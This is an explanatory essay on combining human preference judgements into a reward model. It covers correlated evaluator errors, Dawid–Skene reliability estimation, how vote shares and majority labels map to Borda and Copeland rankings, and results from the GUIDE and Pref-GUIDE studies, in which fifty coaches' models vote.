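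The cost of shared errors is easier to see as a loss of voters. If K evaluators' errors all have variance σ² and every two of them have correlation c, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (K − 1)c)/K. Independent errors would give σ²/K. The K evaluators are therefore worth only

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)c}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 50 evaluators count as about 8.5, and no crowd of any size can count as more than 10.

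| Correlation between errors | 5 evaluators count as | 50 count as | 500 count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 500 | none |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 33.6 | 83.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.1, going from 50 to 500 evaluators adds little. Halving the correlation to 0.05 would make the original 50 equivalent to 14.5 independent evaluators instead of 8.5. A developer might lower the correlation by recruiting evaluators from different backgrounds, showing them clips from different camera angles or, in a system like Pref-GUIDE, using different network designs for the models.

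The formula describes the error of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority is right, though it sometimes works well. Suppose each evaluator is right 75% of the time on nine tenths of the pairs, but only 25% of the time on the remaining tenth, where something misleads everyone. Each is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 81.7% of the time, compared with 83.7% if the evaluators were independent. The majority of a huge crowd is right 90% of the time, because it gets nearly all the misleading pairs wrong. The correlation between two evaluators' correctness is about 0.11, which limits the effective number of evaluators to about nine, and a majority of nine independent evaluators at 70% would also be right 90% of the time.

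This example fits a newer jury theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as more realistic than Condorcet's. When circumstances can mislead voters, a group still becomes more reliable as it grows, under fairly mild conditions, but its accuracy rises only toward the share of cases in which the voters' common evidence points to the right answer.

The effective number can also greatly overstate a group's accuracy. Grofman and colleagues describe a group in which each person would be right 60% of the time alone but copies an opinion leader 20% of the time. The followers are right 68% of the time when the leader is right but only 48% of the time when the leader is wrong, so the majority of a large group almost certainly agrees with the leader and is no more accurate, at 60%. Yet the correlation between two followers is only 0.04, which gives an effective number of 25, and the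 majority of 25 independent evaluators at 60% would be right 85% of the time. If people copied the leader less than a sixth of the time, the followers would be right more than half the time even when the leader was wrong, and the majority of a large enough group would almost always be right. In a labelling project, a senior colleague or a set of worked examples could influence labellers in the same way as the leader.

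If the developer knows which evaluators tend to err together, Shapley and Grofman recommend grouping them into blocs, using the best rule within each bloc to choose its answer, and then treating each bloc as a single voter with its own weight. For example, suppose 30 evaluators from one agency always give the same answer, four others judge independently, and each evaluator is right 70% of the time. If all 34 votes count equally, the agency always wins, so the result is right 70% of the time. Counting the agency as one voter leaves five independent votes and raises accuracy to 83.7%.

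### Estimating reliability without the right answers

Developers seldom know how reliable their evaluators are, since they ask people to judge behaviour precisely because they have no answer key. But patterns of agreement can reveal reliability. If two evaluators err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives

$$2 \times (\text{agreement rate}) - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

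In the panel of one expert and four weaker evaluators, the expert agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while any two of the others agree 52% of the time. We can calculate each evaluator's reliability from these rates without knowing any of the right answers. From the 52%, (2p − 1)² = 0.04, so the weaker evaluators have a reliability of 60%. From the 58%, the expert's value of 2p − 1 is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8, which gives a reliability of 90%.

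Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard method for doing this with real data. They developed it for medical records, where several clinicians may classify the same patient differently. It begins with a provisional answer for every item, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate each evaluator's reliability as the share of items on which they match the current answers. If an answer is only 80% certain, a match counts as 0.8 and a mismatch as 0.2.
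2. Recalculate the probability of each answer from everybody's votes, using the log-odds weights that follow from the new reliabilities.

The table shows these steps for the same five people, assuming that they have judged 10,000 pairs and that every pattern of votes occurs exactly as often as probability theory predicts.

| Round | Expert's estimated reliability | Others' estimated reliability | Chance the expert is right when outvoted 3–2 | Chance the expert is right when outvoted 4–1 |
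|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (majority vote) | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 79% | 70% | 40% | 11% |
| 2 | 78% | 66% | 49% | 21% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% | 53% | 27% |
| 4 | 79% | 63% | 56% | 31% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% | 64% |

The first round overestimates the weaker evaluators, because their own votes helped to make the majority, and underestimates the expert, who was marked wrong whenever the others won. But the expert still matches the majority more often than they do, so the expert gets slightly more weight, and this advantage grows from round to round. By round 3, the method picks the expert's answer when the expert is outvoted 3–2. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and here it takes dozens more rounds to reach the final values, at which point the expert's answer also wins when the expert is outvoted 4–1.

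Grofman and colleagues describe marking a true–false exam without an answer key by scoring each student against the majority. This amounts to stopping after the first estimate, and the first row of estimates shows why that is risky in a small group. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reports the same distortion in medical data. Three radiologists had examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. Scored against the majority, they missed 15%, 25% and 16% of the cases. The full method gave estimates of 24%, 36% and 25%.

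The full method gives each evaluator a table of error rates, with one row for each possible true answer. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues use a three-by-three table for preference labels, covering A, B and a tie, which can identify an evaluator who often calls a tie to avoid choosing. They argue that the resulting scores do not unfairly penalise people who happened to judge ambiguous pairs. This seems only partly true. When evaluators are split on a pair, the estimated answer is uncertain and a mismatch lowers an evaluator's score less, but the model has no term for how difficult a pair is.

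With few judgements per person, the estimates can become extreme. An evaluator who matches the current answer on every item gets a reliability of 100% and an infinite weight. From then on, that person decides every answer they vote on and always appears to be right. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for these models, notes that the standard algorithm often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's original paper. Gao and Zhou prevent this by keeping every estimate slightly above 0 and below 1.

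The method also needs enough evaluators to be better than chance. Five people who are each right 30% of the time agree with one another as often as five who are each right 70% of the time. The votes fit both explanations equally well, but the two give opposite answers to every question, so choosing between them requires an outside assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three common choices: every evaluator is at least 50% reliable, their average is at least 50%, or one particular evaluator is known to reach 50%. Gao and Zhou's guarantee requires the average to be above 50% by a small margin. Some members can then be worse than chance, and the method will reverse their votes. If most people are wrong most of the time, however, starting from the majority vote naturally leads to the reversed solution, in which the few good evaluators look like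 adversaries.

Even when the average is high, a single reliability score can mislead if evaluators are good at different things. Gao and Zhou give an example with two kinds of item, one much rarer than the other. Half of the evaluators are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. Suppose there are 50 evaluators and 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, of which 100 concern a safety risk. The safety specialists guess on the other 99% of pairs, so their estimated reliability is about 50% and their weight is close to zero. On the 100 safety pairs, the method therefore relies on evaluators who are guessing and is right about half the time, while an equal vote would be right on 99% of them. A developer who cares most about rare cases should estimate reliability separately for those cases, if there are enough of them.

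Shared bias is harder to deal with, because it makes evaluators agree more often, and this method treats agreement as a sign of reliability. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the key assumption that evaluators' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed. Under that assumption, evaluators can agree more often than chance only because their responses all track the true answer.

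Suppose three evaluators always choose the longer of two answers, and the longer answer is better 60% of the time. Two careful evaluators judge independently and are each right 80% of the time. Because the three always agree, Dawid and Skene's method estimates their reliability at 100%. It estimates each careful evaluator's reliability at 56%, which is how often each agrees with the three. Its final labels always favor the longer answer, so they are right 60% of the time, no better than an equal vote, but the method assigns them 100% confidence. A developer who knew about the bias could treat the three as one voter and use them only to break ties between the careful evaluators. This vote would be right 83% of the time.

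The same problem may affect the X-ray study. The second radiologist appeared to be the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the data would also fit correlated errors between the first and the third. We can't distinguish these explanations with only three evaluators. Their yes-or-no answers form eight patterns, which supply seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns (two error rates for each person and the share of true cases). Four evaluators supply 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so we can use the six extra frequencies to test whether the model fits. This test can reveal a group of evaluators who agree with one another more than their agreement with everyone else would predict.

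The method cannot detect a bias that the whole panel shares equally. If everyone prefers longer answers to the same degree, the votes look just like those of an accurate panel, and the method mistakes r* + b for the intended reward. Pref-GUIDE's second pass supplies 50 votes on every pair, which is plenty for estimating reliability. But if most of the models learned the same shortcut, their agreement would raise their estimated reliability, and the few that avoided it would lose weight.

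Detecting such a bias requires evidence from outside the panel, such as pairs for which the developer has established the answer independently. With a hundred of these pairs, the developer could estimate the reliability of an evaluator who is right 70% of the time to within about nine percentage points. The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. If the longer answer is better in most of them, an evaluator who judges by length will score well. Pairs with a long wrong answer and a short correct one test for that bias directly, and similar pairs could test for other shared biases that researchers have measured in judgements of text.

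## What the consensus reward measures

A vote gives each pair of clips a label, and the new reward model has to turn thousands of these labels into one score per clip. If a pair shares no clips with other pairs, the fitted difference between its two scores reproduces the vote share. But most clips belong to many pairs. When no set of scores can reproduce all the vote shares, training produces a compromise, which depends on whether the labels are vote shares or majority labels.

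### From votes to scores

Write $y_{ij}$ for the share of the vote that clip i wins against clip j. At the minimum of the loss, the pulls of all the labels on a clip (each the label minus the predicted chance) cancel:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} y_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The left side is the clip's total vote share against all its rivals, and the right side is the total the model predicts. Individual predictions can be wrong, but each clip's errors sum to zero.

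If every pair comes up equally often and the model can give each clip any score, a clip with a higher total vote share must have a higher reward. This is because counting each clip as tying with itself adds 0.5 to both sides, which makes the right side the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every clip.

Voting theorists call this total the Borda count, after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In its usual form, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every rival ranked below it. An option's average points per voter equal its total vote share. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what it implies for RLHF.

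With majority labels, every $y_{ij}$ is 0 or 1, so the left side is the number of rivals the clip beats by majority. Copeland's rule ranks options by this number. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives both results from a single lemma.

Training on vote shares is similar to pooling labels, because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label. Fifty separate labels on one pair, 37 of them for A, have the same effect as one label of 0.74 with 50 times the weight. Pref-GUIDE differs from pooling by also counting the predicted votes of coaches who never judged the pair.

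### Five evaluators and two winners

Suppose three evaluators rank three clips A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and B beats C unanimously. The total vote shares are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 for B, and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C.

Majority labels therefore put A first, with two wins to B's one. Vote shares put B first, because solving the equations with C's reward set to zero gives B a reward of 1.55 and A a reward of 1.24.

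| Pair | Actual vote share of the first clip | Share predicted by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model wrongly ranks B above A, and more training would not help. To rank A above B, it would have to predict a larger win for A over C or a smaller win for B over C, but it already overestimates A's win and underestimates B's.

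If the program never compared anything with C, A would beat B by 0.41. Including C makes B win, even though nobody ranks C first, because the comparisons with C show that two evaluators put A last, while nobody puts B below second. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the typical effect of the Borda count, which favours options that many people find acceptable over options with narrower but stronger support. Critics usually object that it rewards blandness.

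It also encourages tactical voting. If the three who prefer A claimed to rank the clips A, C, B, the totals would become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that evaluators who understand how a company combines their answers have a reason to misreport them.

### Limits of the derivation

Real data seldom contain every pair equally often. In the example, if the data contain twice as many comparisons of A with B as of either one with C, the fitted rewards of A and B are equal. If the ratio is higher, A comes first. So the same five people with the same opinions can produce either winner, depending on how often the developer collects each pair.

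Pref-GUIDE compares clips only within five-second windows, so a clip's total vote share shows how it compared with the clips just before and after it. The fitted reward does account for how good those nearby clips are. A clip that gets 60% of the vote against good clips can end up above one that gets 70% against poor clips, if a chain of comparisons connects them. But the result is no longer a Borda ranking of the whole recording.

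Comparing all clips with one another would cause a different problem. An agent stuck in a corner for a minute produces about 120 nearly identical clips, and each would count as a separate alternative. Clips that do well against the corner clips would gain on all the others because the agent was stuck for so long. Language models produce the same effect when they phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives less weight to items in crowded regions. Someone still has to decide how similar items must be to count as crowded.

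The derivation also lets each clip's score vary independently, but a neural network computes all scores with the same weights, so changing one score changes others. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, notes that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank B above A even if every evaluator prefers A. This is because the fit depends most on the comparisons that affect the loss most, which may not include a unanimous pair. Networks that learn their own features are more flexible, although Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that the failure extends to some richer reward models.

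Majority labels have a further problem with the size of the gaps. In the five-evaluator example, A's two majority wins require the predicted chances to add up to exactly 2, which no finite rewards can achieve, so the gaps keep growing during training, as they can in a single coach's model. The proof by Xiao and colleagues assumes that the loss has a minimum, yet it has none whenever one option beats all the others, which is the case their main theorem is about. The ranking can be rescued with a small penalty on large rewards, which Siththaranjan and colleagues include in their own theorem. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$, the condition for each clip becomes

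$$\text{number of majority wins} = \text{predicted total} + \lambda r_i$$

and the right side still rises with $r_i$, so the order is the same for any λ above zero. The gaps are not. In the example, A leads B by 1.8 when λ is 0.1, by 3.4 when it is 0.01, and by 5.2 when it is 0.001. These numbers reflect the developer's settings and contain no information about how strongly the five people agreed.

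### How random votes flatten the reward

With vote shares, the size of a gap does carry information, but unreliable voters distort it. Suppose a fraction q of the voters choose at random and all the others prefer A. Half of the random votes also go to A, so A's expected share is 1 − q/2. If the pair stands alone, the fitted gap is

$$\ln\frac{1 - q/2}{q/2} = \ln\frac{2-q}{q}$$

This is the largest gap that the pair can have, however much better A is.

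| Fraction voting at random | Highest expected vote share | Largest gap for a single pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 3.66 |
| 10% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.41 |

Gaps can add up across several clips. If half the voters are random and the rest agree on the order A, B, C, the fitted gap between A and C is 1.51. The gap would be much larger without the random voters.

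Random voting need not change the order. If the same fraction q of votes is random on every pair, a share of s becomes (1 − q)s + q/2, which moves every total towards the middle by the same proportion. In the five-evaluator example with q = 0.5, the expected totals become 1.1 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.7 for C. B still leads, but its advantage over C falls from 1.55 to 0.69 and its advantage over A from 0.31 to 0.14. A test that checks only which of two clips scores higher would not detect the random votes.

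A flattened reward causes problems when an agent trains on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the behaviours an agent currently produces, a standard class of training algorithms improves the agent slowly, however accurate the ranking is. Halving all the gaps cuts the variance of the scores to a quarter. In chatbot training, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal trained model then multiplies the original model's odds of one answer over another by $e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$, where β sets how strongly the reward counts. At β = 2, a gap of 2.94 multiplies the odds by 361, but a gap of 1.10 multiplies them by only 9. In a game, if the learned reward is added to the game's own reward, as the coaches' feedback was in GUIDE, flattening the learned reward reduces its influence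 on the total.

Multiplying the reward by a constant only partly compensates for flattening, because flattening shrinks large gaps by a greater factor than small ones. If half the voters choose at random, the gap for a 60% majority among the others falls from 0.41 to 0.20, while the gap for a 95% majority falls from 2.94 to 0.97. After rescaling, serious mistakes would still look too similar to minor ones. Rescaling also magnifies any errors the reward model has learned.

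Flattening can change the order of clips when it affects some more than others. Suppose only 10 of 50 models come from coaches who saw the treasure. Those 10 all rank the treasure clip above every other clip, and the other 40 split evenly, so the treasure clip gets 60% of the vote in each comparison. All 50 models can evaluate a clip of steady exploration, and it gets 75% against each ordinary clip. If the comparison set includes two or more ordinary clips, the exploration clip has a higher total vote share and a higher reward than the treasure clip. Labeling each pair by majority vote would instead rank the treasure clip first, because it wins every comparison 60–40.

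But majority labels amplify chance errors in the vote. If 25 of 50 voters are reliable and split 15 to 10 in favour of A, and the other 25 vote at random, A loses about 11% of the time and ties about 10%. When A gets 24 of the 50 votes, the vote-share label is 0.48, which barely affects training, but the majority label is 0, the same as if all 50 had preferred B.

### Predicted voters and majority winners

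Two theoretical results seem to support opposite choices of label. One, from *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019), supports the Borda count when learned models vote in place of people. The researchers were building a system for a non-profit that distributes donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each answered about 100 questions such as "which of these two organisations should get this donation?" The researchers fitted a model to each person, and for every new donation the models ranked hundreds of possible recipients and voted. This is very close to the relabelling step in Pref-GUIDE. The models predicted about 90% of pairwise choices correctly, so the researchers wanted a voting rule whose result would hold despite the wrong predictions.

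They assume that voter i has a true ranking $\sigma_i^*$ and that the model of that voter produces a ranking σ with probability

$$P(\sigma) \propto \varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\, \sigma_i^*)}$$

where d is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. This is the Mallows model. Statisticians normally use it for people who make errors about one shared truth, but here each person has a separate truth and only the prediction is noisy. Near φ = 0 the predictions are almost perfect, and at φ = 1 they are random. Two options that are next to each other in the true ranking come out in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is 80% at φ = 0.25. Options further apart rarely switch places. At φ = 0.25, the chance that a model moves an option up by five or more places is at most 0.13%.

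Each model misplaces an option by only a few places, and the models err independently, so the option's average position hardly changes. Kahng and colleagues prove that if two options are far enough apart in the true Borda count, the chance that the predicted votes reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters. This guarantee does not cover options with nearly equal counts.

Rules that follow the majority, including Copeland's, can fail however many voters there are. The proof uses a larger version of the five-evaluator example. Suppose there are 40 options, 60% of voters rank A first and B second, and 40% rank B first and A last. The real majority prefers A to B. At φ = 0.25, the first group's models get this pair wrong 20% of the time because A and B are neighbours in their rankings, while the second group's models almost never get it wrong. A's predicted share is therefore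 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and B wins. Adding voters makes the wrong result more certain. At this error rate, this pattern of rankings can overturn any majority for A below 62.5%.

The Borda count avoids this reversal only because it never put A first. B's true average is 38.4 points, and A's is 23.4. "Robust" here means that the predicted and real votes produce the same Borda winner, whether or not people should want that winner.

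Kahng and colleagues simulated 100 voters and 40 options to check how often noise reversed a pair in the Borda ranking. When the voters' true rankings all clustered around one common order, they saw no reversals at φ = 0.3 or below. At φ = 0.9, where neighbouring options are ordered correctly only 53% of the time, noise reversed nearly tied pairs almost half the time, but errors fell quickly as the difference in average points grew. The simulations did not include a majority rule, so the evidence that such rules do worse comes only from the constructed case.

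Xiao and colleagues study a different failure. They take the votes as correct and ask whether the reward matches them. If each pair is labeled with the majority's choice, all voters rank every option, and all pairs count equally, an option that beats each rival by majority always gets the highest reward. So does an option that more than half the voters rank first. Labels that record vote shares guarantee neither result, as the five-evaluator example shows.

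They also argue that ordinary RLHF has this virtue by accident, because developers usually pay for only one judgement per pair. Each label is then 0 or 1, and the reward ranks first any option that wins all its recorded comparisons. But those labels need not match what most people want. Suppose we pick one of the five evaluators at random to judge each pair. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, because it always beats C and beats A with probability 0.4. In the remaining 24%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no option comes first. A, the majority's favourite, is therefore less likely to come first than B. A network trained on a large dataset also tends to average over similar pairs, which brings the reward back towards vote shares.

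Getting real majorities takes several judgements per pair, which Xiao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method. Learned models of evaluators supply extra votes with little added effort, but those votes contain prediction errors, and Kahng and colleagues found that such errors make majority rules fragile. Majority labels make most sense when the developer wants the majority to prevail and either people cast the votes themselves or the majorities are large. Vote shares are safer when the votes come from models and a broadly acceptable compromise is enough. Neither theorem covers the case where most of the models have learned the same shortcut, because Kahng and colleagues assume independent errors and Xiao and colleagues assume none.

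### How far a vote can fall short of average welfare

A developer may care more about how well the system serves people on average than about who wins a vote. Votes measure this imperfectly because a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Poorer students badly need that information. The learned reward is higher for answers that omit the grant, although including it would do more good in total.

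The students' income is hidden context, meaning something that affects the judgements but is not available to the reward model. An evaluator's identity is also hidden context, and a vote share leaves it out even when the developer has a separate model of each person. Whether the reward still ranks options by average value depends on how people differ. Under mild conditions, it does if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. It may not if the deviations are larger for some options, as with the grant. No method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, because populations with different averages can produce identical data.

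Random slips in people's choices give some information about how strongly they prefer an option, but often too little. In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of users prefer an option by 1 unit and 30% dislike it by a much larger amount, say 10. The average value is −2.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses the option 73% of the time and the second almost never, so it wins 51% of the vote. If the 30% disliked it even more, the result would barely change, because they already vote against it almost every time.

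Taking the majority label would also give the wrong option here, but it works better when disagreement is symmetric around the average. Aouad and colleagues prove that the majority then always favours the option with the higher average value, while the ordinary fit can get the order wrong. Their method applies this idea without collecting several votes per pair. It changes the loss to count only whether the model predicts each choice correctly. In a test on 200 personas simulated by a language model, whose preferences were not symmetric, the standard reward disagreed with the personas' average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the new one on 8%.

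Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst case. They put everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and divide the best achievable average by the average that a method actually achieves. The result, called distortion, is 1 for a perfect method. The worst case depends on how consistently people choose. If a person picks the best possible option over the worst 99% of the time, any method that uses one comparison per person can have a distortion of at least 2.34, which means it may deliver less than half of the achievable value. The Borda count's worst case is higher than 2.34 but no higher than 5.5. Nash learning from human feedback has a worst case of 2.34, the lowest possible. It trains a policy directly on the pairwise votes, without reducing them to one score per item, so that no alternative policy would beat it on average.

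These limits for the Borda count assume that the agent can freely choose the highest-scoring option. When a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour, the distortion of ordinary RLHF can grow exponentially with people's consistency. The proof uses three options, one of which appears in nearly all the comparisons. The reward model then scores the other two mainly by their results against the common one, and can rank them in the wrong order. If the agent can move only between those two, it picks the worse one. When the choice of one item in a pair depends on the other, the distortion has no upper limit. Pref-GUIDE always draws both clips from the same five seconds, so the guarantee for the Borda count does not apply to it. These results come from worst cases that the researchers constructed, so they don't show that the loss is large in practice.

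Later work tries to tighten the guarantees. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) derives bounds that depend on the number of features people care about instead of the number of options, so adding near-duplicate options does not weaken them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the optimal guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups of users at once, since a good average can hide a bad result for one group.

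More information per person would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons from each evaluator instead of one can be enough to work out what types of people a population contains. They add that the time someone takes to answer may indicate how strong a preference is. Pref-GUIDE starts with far more information, since each coach gives hundreds of graded scores, but the vote discards the grades.

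## What happened when fifty people's reward models voted

Ji and Chen tested voting on feedback from real people, which is not standard in this field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms were tested with people other than their authors. Simulated evaluators make only the errors programmed into them, whereas the coaches in GUIDE could be slow, distracted or mistaken in ways nobody had planned. The researchers could also use the games' scores to check, without asking the coaches, whether a learned reward led to better play.

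### Which coaches trained good agents

Before coaching, all 50 participants took six short tests. They lined up a ball with a target by eye, clicked when a screen changed colour, predicted where a moving ball would go, compared rotated shapes, fitted shapes together, and identified a maze from a video of an agent moving through it.

In the treasure game, the agent loses a point for every step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure, and each attempt lasts at most 15 seconds. Hide-and-seek is scored the same way, but the agent has to catch a fleeing opponent instead of reaching a treasure. Until an agent first succeeds, it loses one point per step whatever it does, so the score doesn't show which moves were good, and the coaches supplied those hints instead.

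Zhang and colleagues compared the coached agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm, DDPG, but received only the game's own reward. In the two maze games, the coached agents had success rates up to 30% higher and needed about half the training time to reach the same level. In bowling, where every roll earns a score, coaching made little difference. Some of the benefit seems to have come from exploration. After two minutes of coaching, agents in the treasure game were already uncovering the maze faster than uncoached agents, which caught up later.

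Coaches with higher test scores trained better agents on average, with a reported p-value of 0.001. If test scores were unrelated to coaching, a link at least this strong would appear in about one in a thousand studies. Zhang and colleagues also report a Pearson correlation of 7.522, which is impossible because correlations lie between −1 and 1. A misplaced decimal point probably doesn't explain the error, because a correlation of 0.75 among 50 people would have a p-value far below 0.001. The number may be the slope of a regression line.

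Under the standard test, the p-value implies a correlation of about 0.45, so test scores would account for about a fifth of the variation in the agents' performance. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a random member of the top 15 would train a better agent than a random member of the other 35 about 71% of the time. The top 15 therefore probably include some people who train agents poorly, and the other 35 probably include some who train them well.

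The mental rotation and shape-fitting tests were the best predictors overall, and people with fast reactions tended to train better hide-and-seek agents. Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024) says these abilities influence how well a person can guide an AI, but the study measured only a correlation. For example, people who often play video games might do better at both the tests and the coaching.

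*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) reports a related study of 50 people with the same games and tests. These coaches clicked a positive or negative button, and the agent learned to take the actions it predicted they would approve of, without using the game's reward. People who scored higher on the tests again trained better agents, most clearly in the treasure game (p < 0.01). In the other two games, the link with the overall test score was positive but not statistically significant.

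The CREW analysis left out the maze-recognition test because nearly everyone did equally well on it. It compared five tests and an overall score with three games and a total, giving 24 correlations. About one of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The paper describes eight significant ones, but they overlap because the total depends heavily on the treasure game. Zhang and colleagues draw no general conclusion from these early results. It is unclear whether any of the 50 people took part in both studies, so CREW may not independently confirm GUIDE.

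### One coach's model against fifty

For Pref-GUIDE, Ji and Chen restored each coach's agent, including its network and stored experience, to its state when the coaching stopped. The agents then trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in each of the other games, with a learned reward in place of the coach. The reward came from GUIDE's score-predicting model, a preference model fitted to the agent's own coach, or the consensus of all the coaches' models. Since all three rewards were tested on the same restored agents, differences in the results should come from the rewards, apart from chance.

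Ji and Chen also included agents without a coach. Some learned from the game's reward alone. In the two maze games, others also received an expert-designed reward for exploring while the treasure or opponent was out of sight and for approaching it once it was in view.

The researchers tested the agents every minute in bowling and every two minutes in the other games, and averaged each result over five runs with different random seeds. The repeated runs show how much the results depend on chance during training, but not how much they would change with a different 50 people. The paper plots the results as learning curves, and its text ranks the methods without giving the size of the differences.

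With the top 15 coaches, the single-coach preference models beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 coaches, they fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure game.

That second result is worse than it sounds, because the 50 agents include the top 15. To use made-up numbers, if the preference models raised the success rate of the top 15 by 10 points over GUIDE, but the average for all 50 was 1 point lower, the other 35 must have done nearly 6 points worse than under GUIDE. Whatever the top 15 actually gained on average, the others must have lost at least 43% as much.

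Ji and Chen blame noise and bias from weaker coaches. Slow reactions could also contribute. If a coach responds later than GUIDE assumes, a model that predicts scores can still learn that a long good stretch is better than a long bad one, but the delay can easily reverse comparisons between clips only seconds apart.

Voting did about equally well with the top 15 coaches and with all 50, and Ji and Chen rank it first overall. The other methods that used coaches did better with the top 15. Voting also had the largest share of coaches whose agents reached each level of performance, so its higher average did not come from a few excellent agents. Some of this evenness follows from the design, because when all 50 models vote, every agent gets nearly the same feedback in the second phase, and its own coach's model casts only one of the 50 votes.

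In both maze games, voting even beat the reward designed by experts. Zhang and colleagues had called that reward an upper bound on GUIDE because it has no noise or delay. But a reward without noise can still encourage the wrong behaviour. A reward based on straight-line distance, for instance, penalises an agent for taking a necessary detour around a wall, while a person watching might approve. The result shows that human feedback can beat this expert design, but a better-tuned one might still win. The comparison also covers all of training, so the live coaching at the start may have contributed to the advantage.

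Ji and Chen present four pairs of clips from the treasure game. The panel favoured an agent that explored over one that stalled near the start, and in two pairs it favoured moving towards a visible treasure over moving away from it. It had no strong preference between two agents that explored equally well. The two treasure pairs are weak evidence that the models did not simply learn to reward a larger visible area, since that shortcut gives no obvious reason to approach a treasure already in view. However, four chosen examples give little indication of how often the panel was right, and people would probably find these pairs easy to judge too.

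### Vote shares, majority labels and pooled data

Ji and Chen tested individual parts of their method only on the top 15 group. For the single-coach models, performance dropped noticeably when they removed either the five-second window or the rule that treats small differences as ties. For voting, they compared vote shares with majority labels and with a single model trained on everyone's pooled data.

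Vote shares beat majority labels in all three games. This fits the theory that majority labels amplify chance errors in a close vote. Ji and Chen similarly attribute the result to the information that vote shares contain about disagreement.

A simpler explanation may be that majority labels let the gaps between clips keep growing, while labels between 0 and 1 prevent this. Replacing every majority label with 0.9 or 0.1 would limit the gaps without recording how divided the panel was. If those labels worked as well as vote shares, the benefit would not come from the information about disagreement.

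Ji and Chen's paper is inconsistent about pooling. They first write that vote shares did better in all three games, as they do in the figure caption, but in the next sentence they write that pooling did better in bowling. The more specific statement is more likely to be correct, so voting probably did better than pooling in the two maze games and worse in bowling.

The result in bowling is plausible. The single-coach models had only half as much data there as in the other games, so pooling could help more. Bowling clips also look similar across agents, and Ji and Chen saw less inconsistency in the coaches' scores than in the maze games. A pooled model would therefore have had fewer conflicting labels in its training data.

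Bowling results may also be noisier. Zhang and colleagues tested each saved agent on just one game of ten rolls, compared with 100 attempts in each maze game. If the number of pins varies by about 3 from roll to roll, luck alone shifts a game's score by about 9 pins. Averaging over many agents and runs reduces this error, but it is hard to tell whether pooling's lead in bowling is due to chance without knowing how large the lead is.

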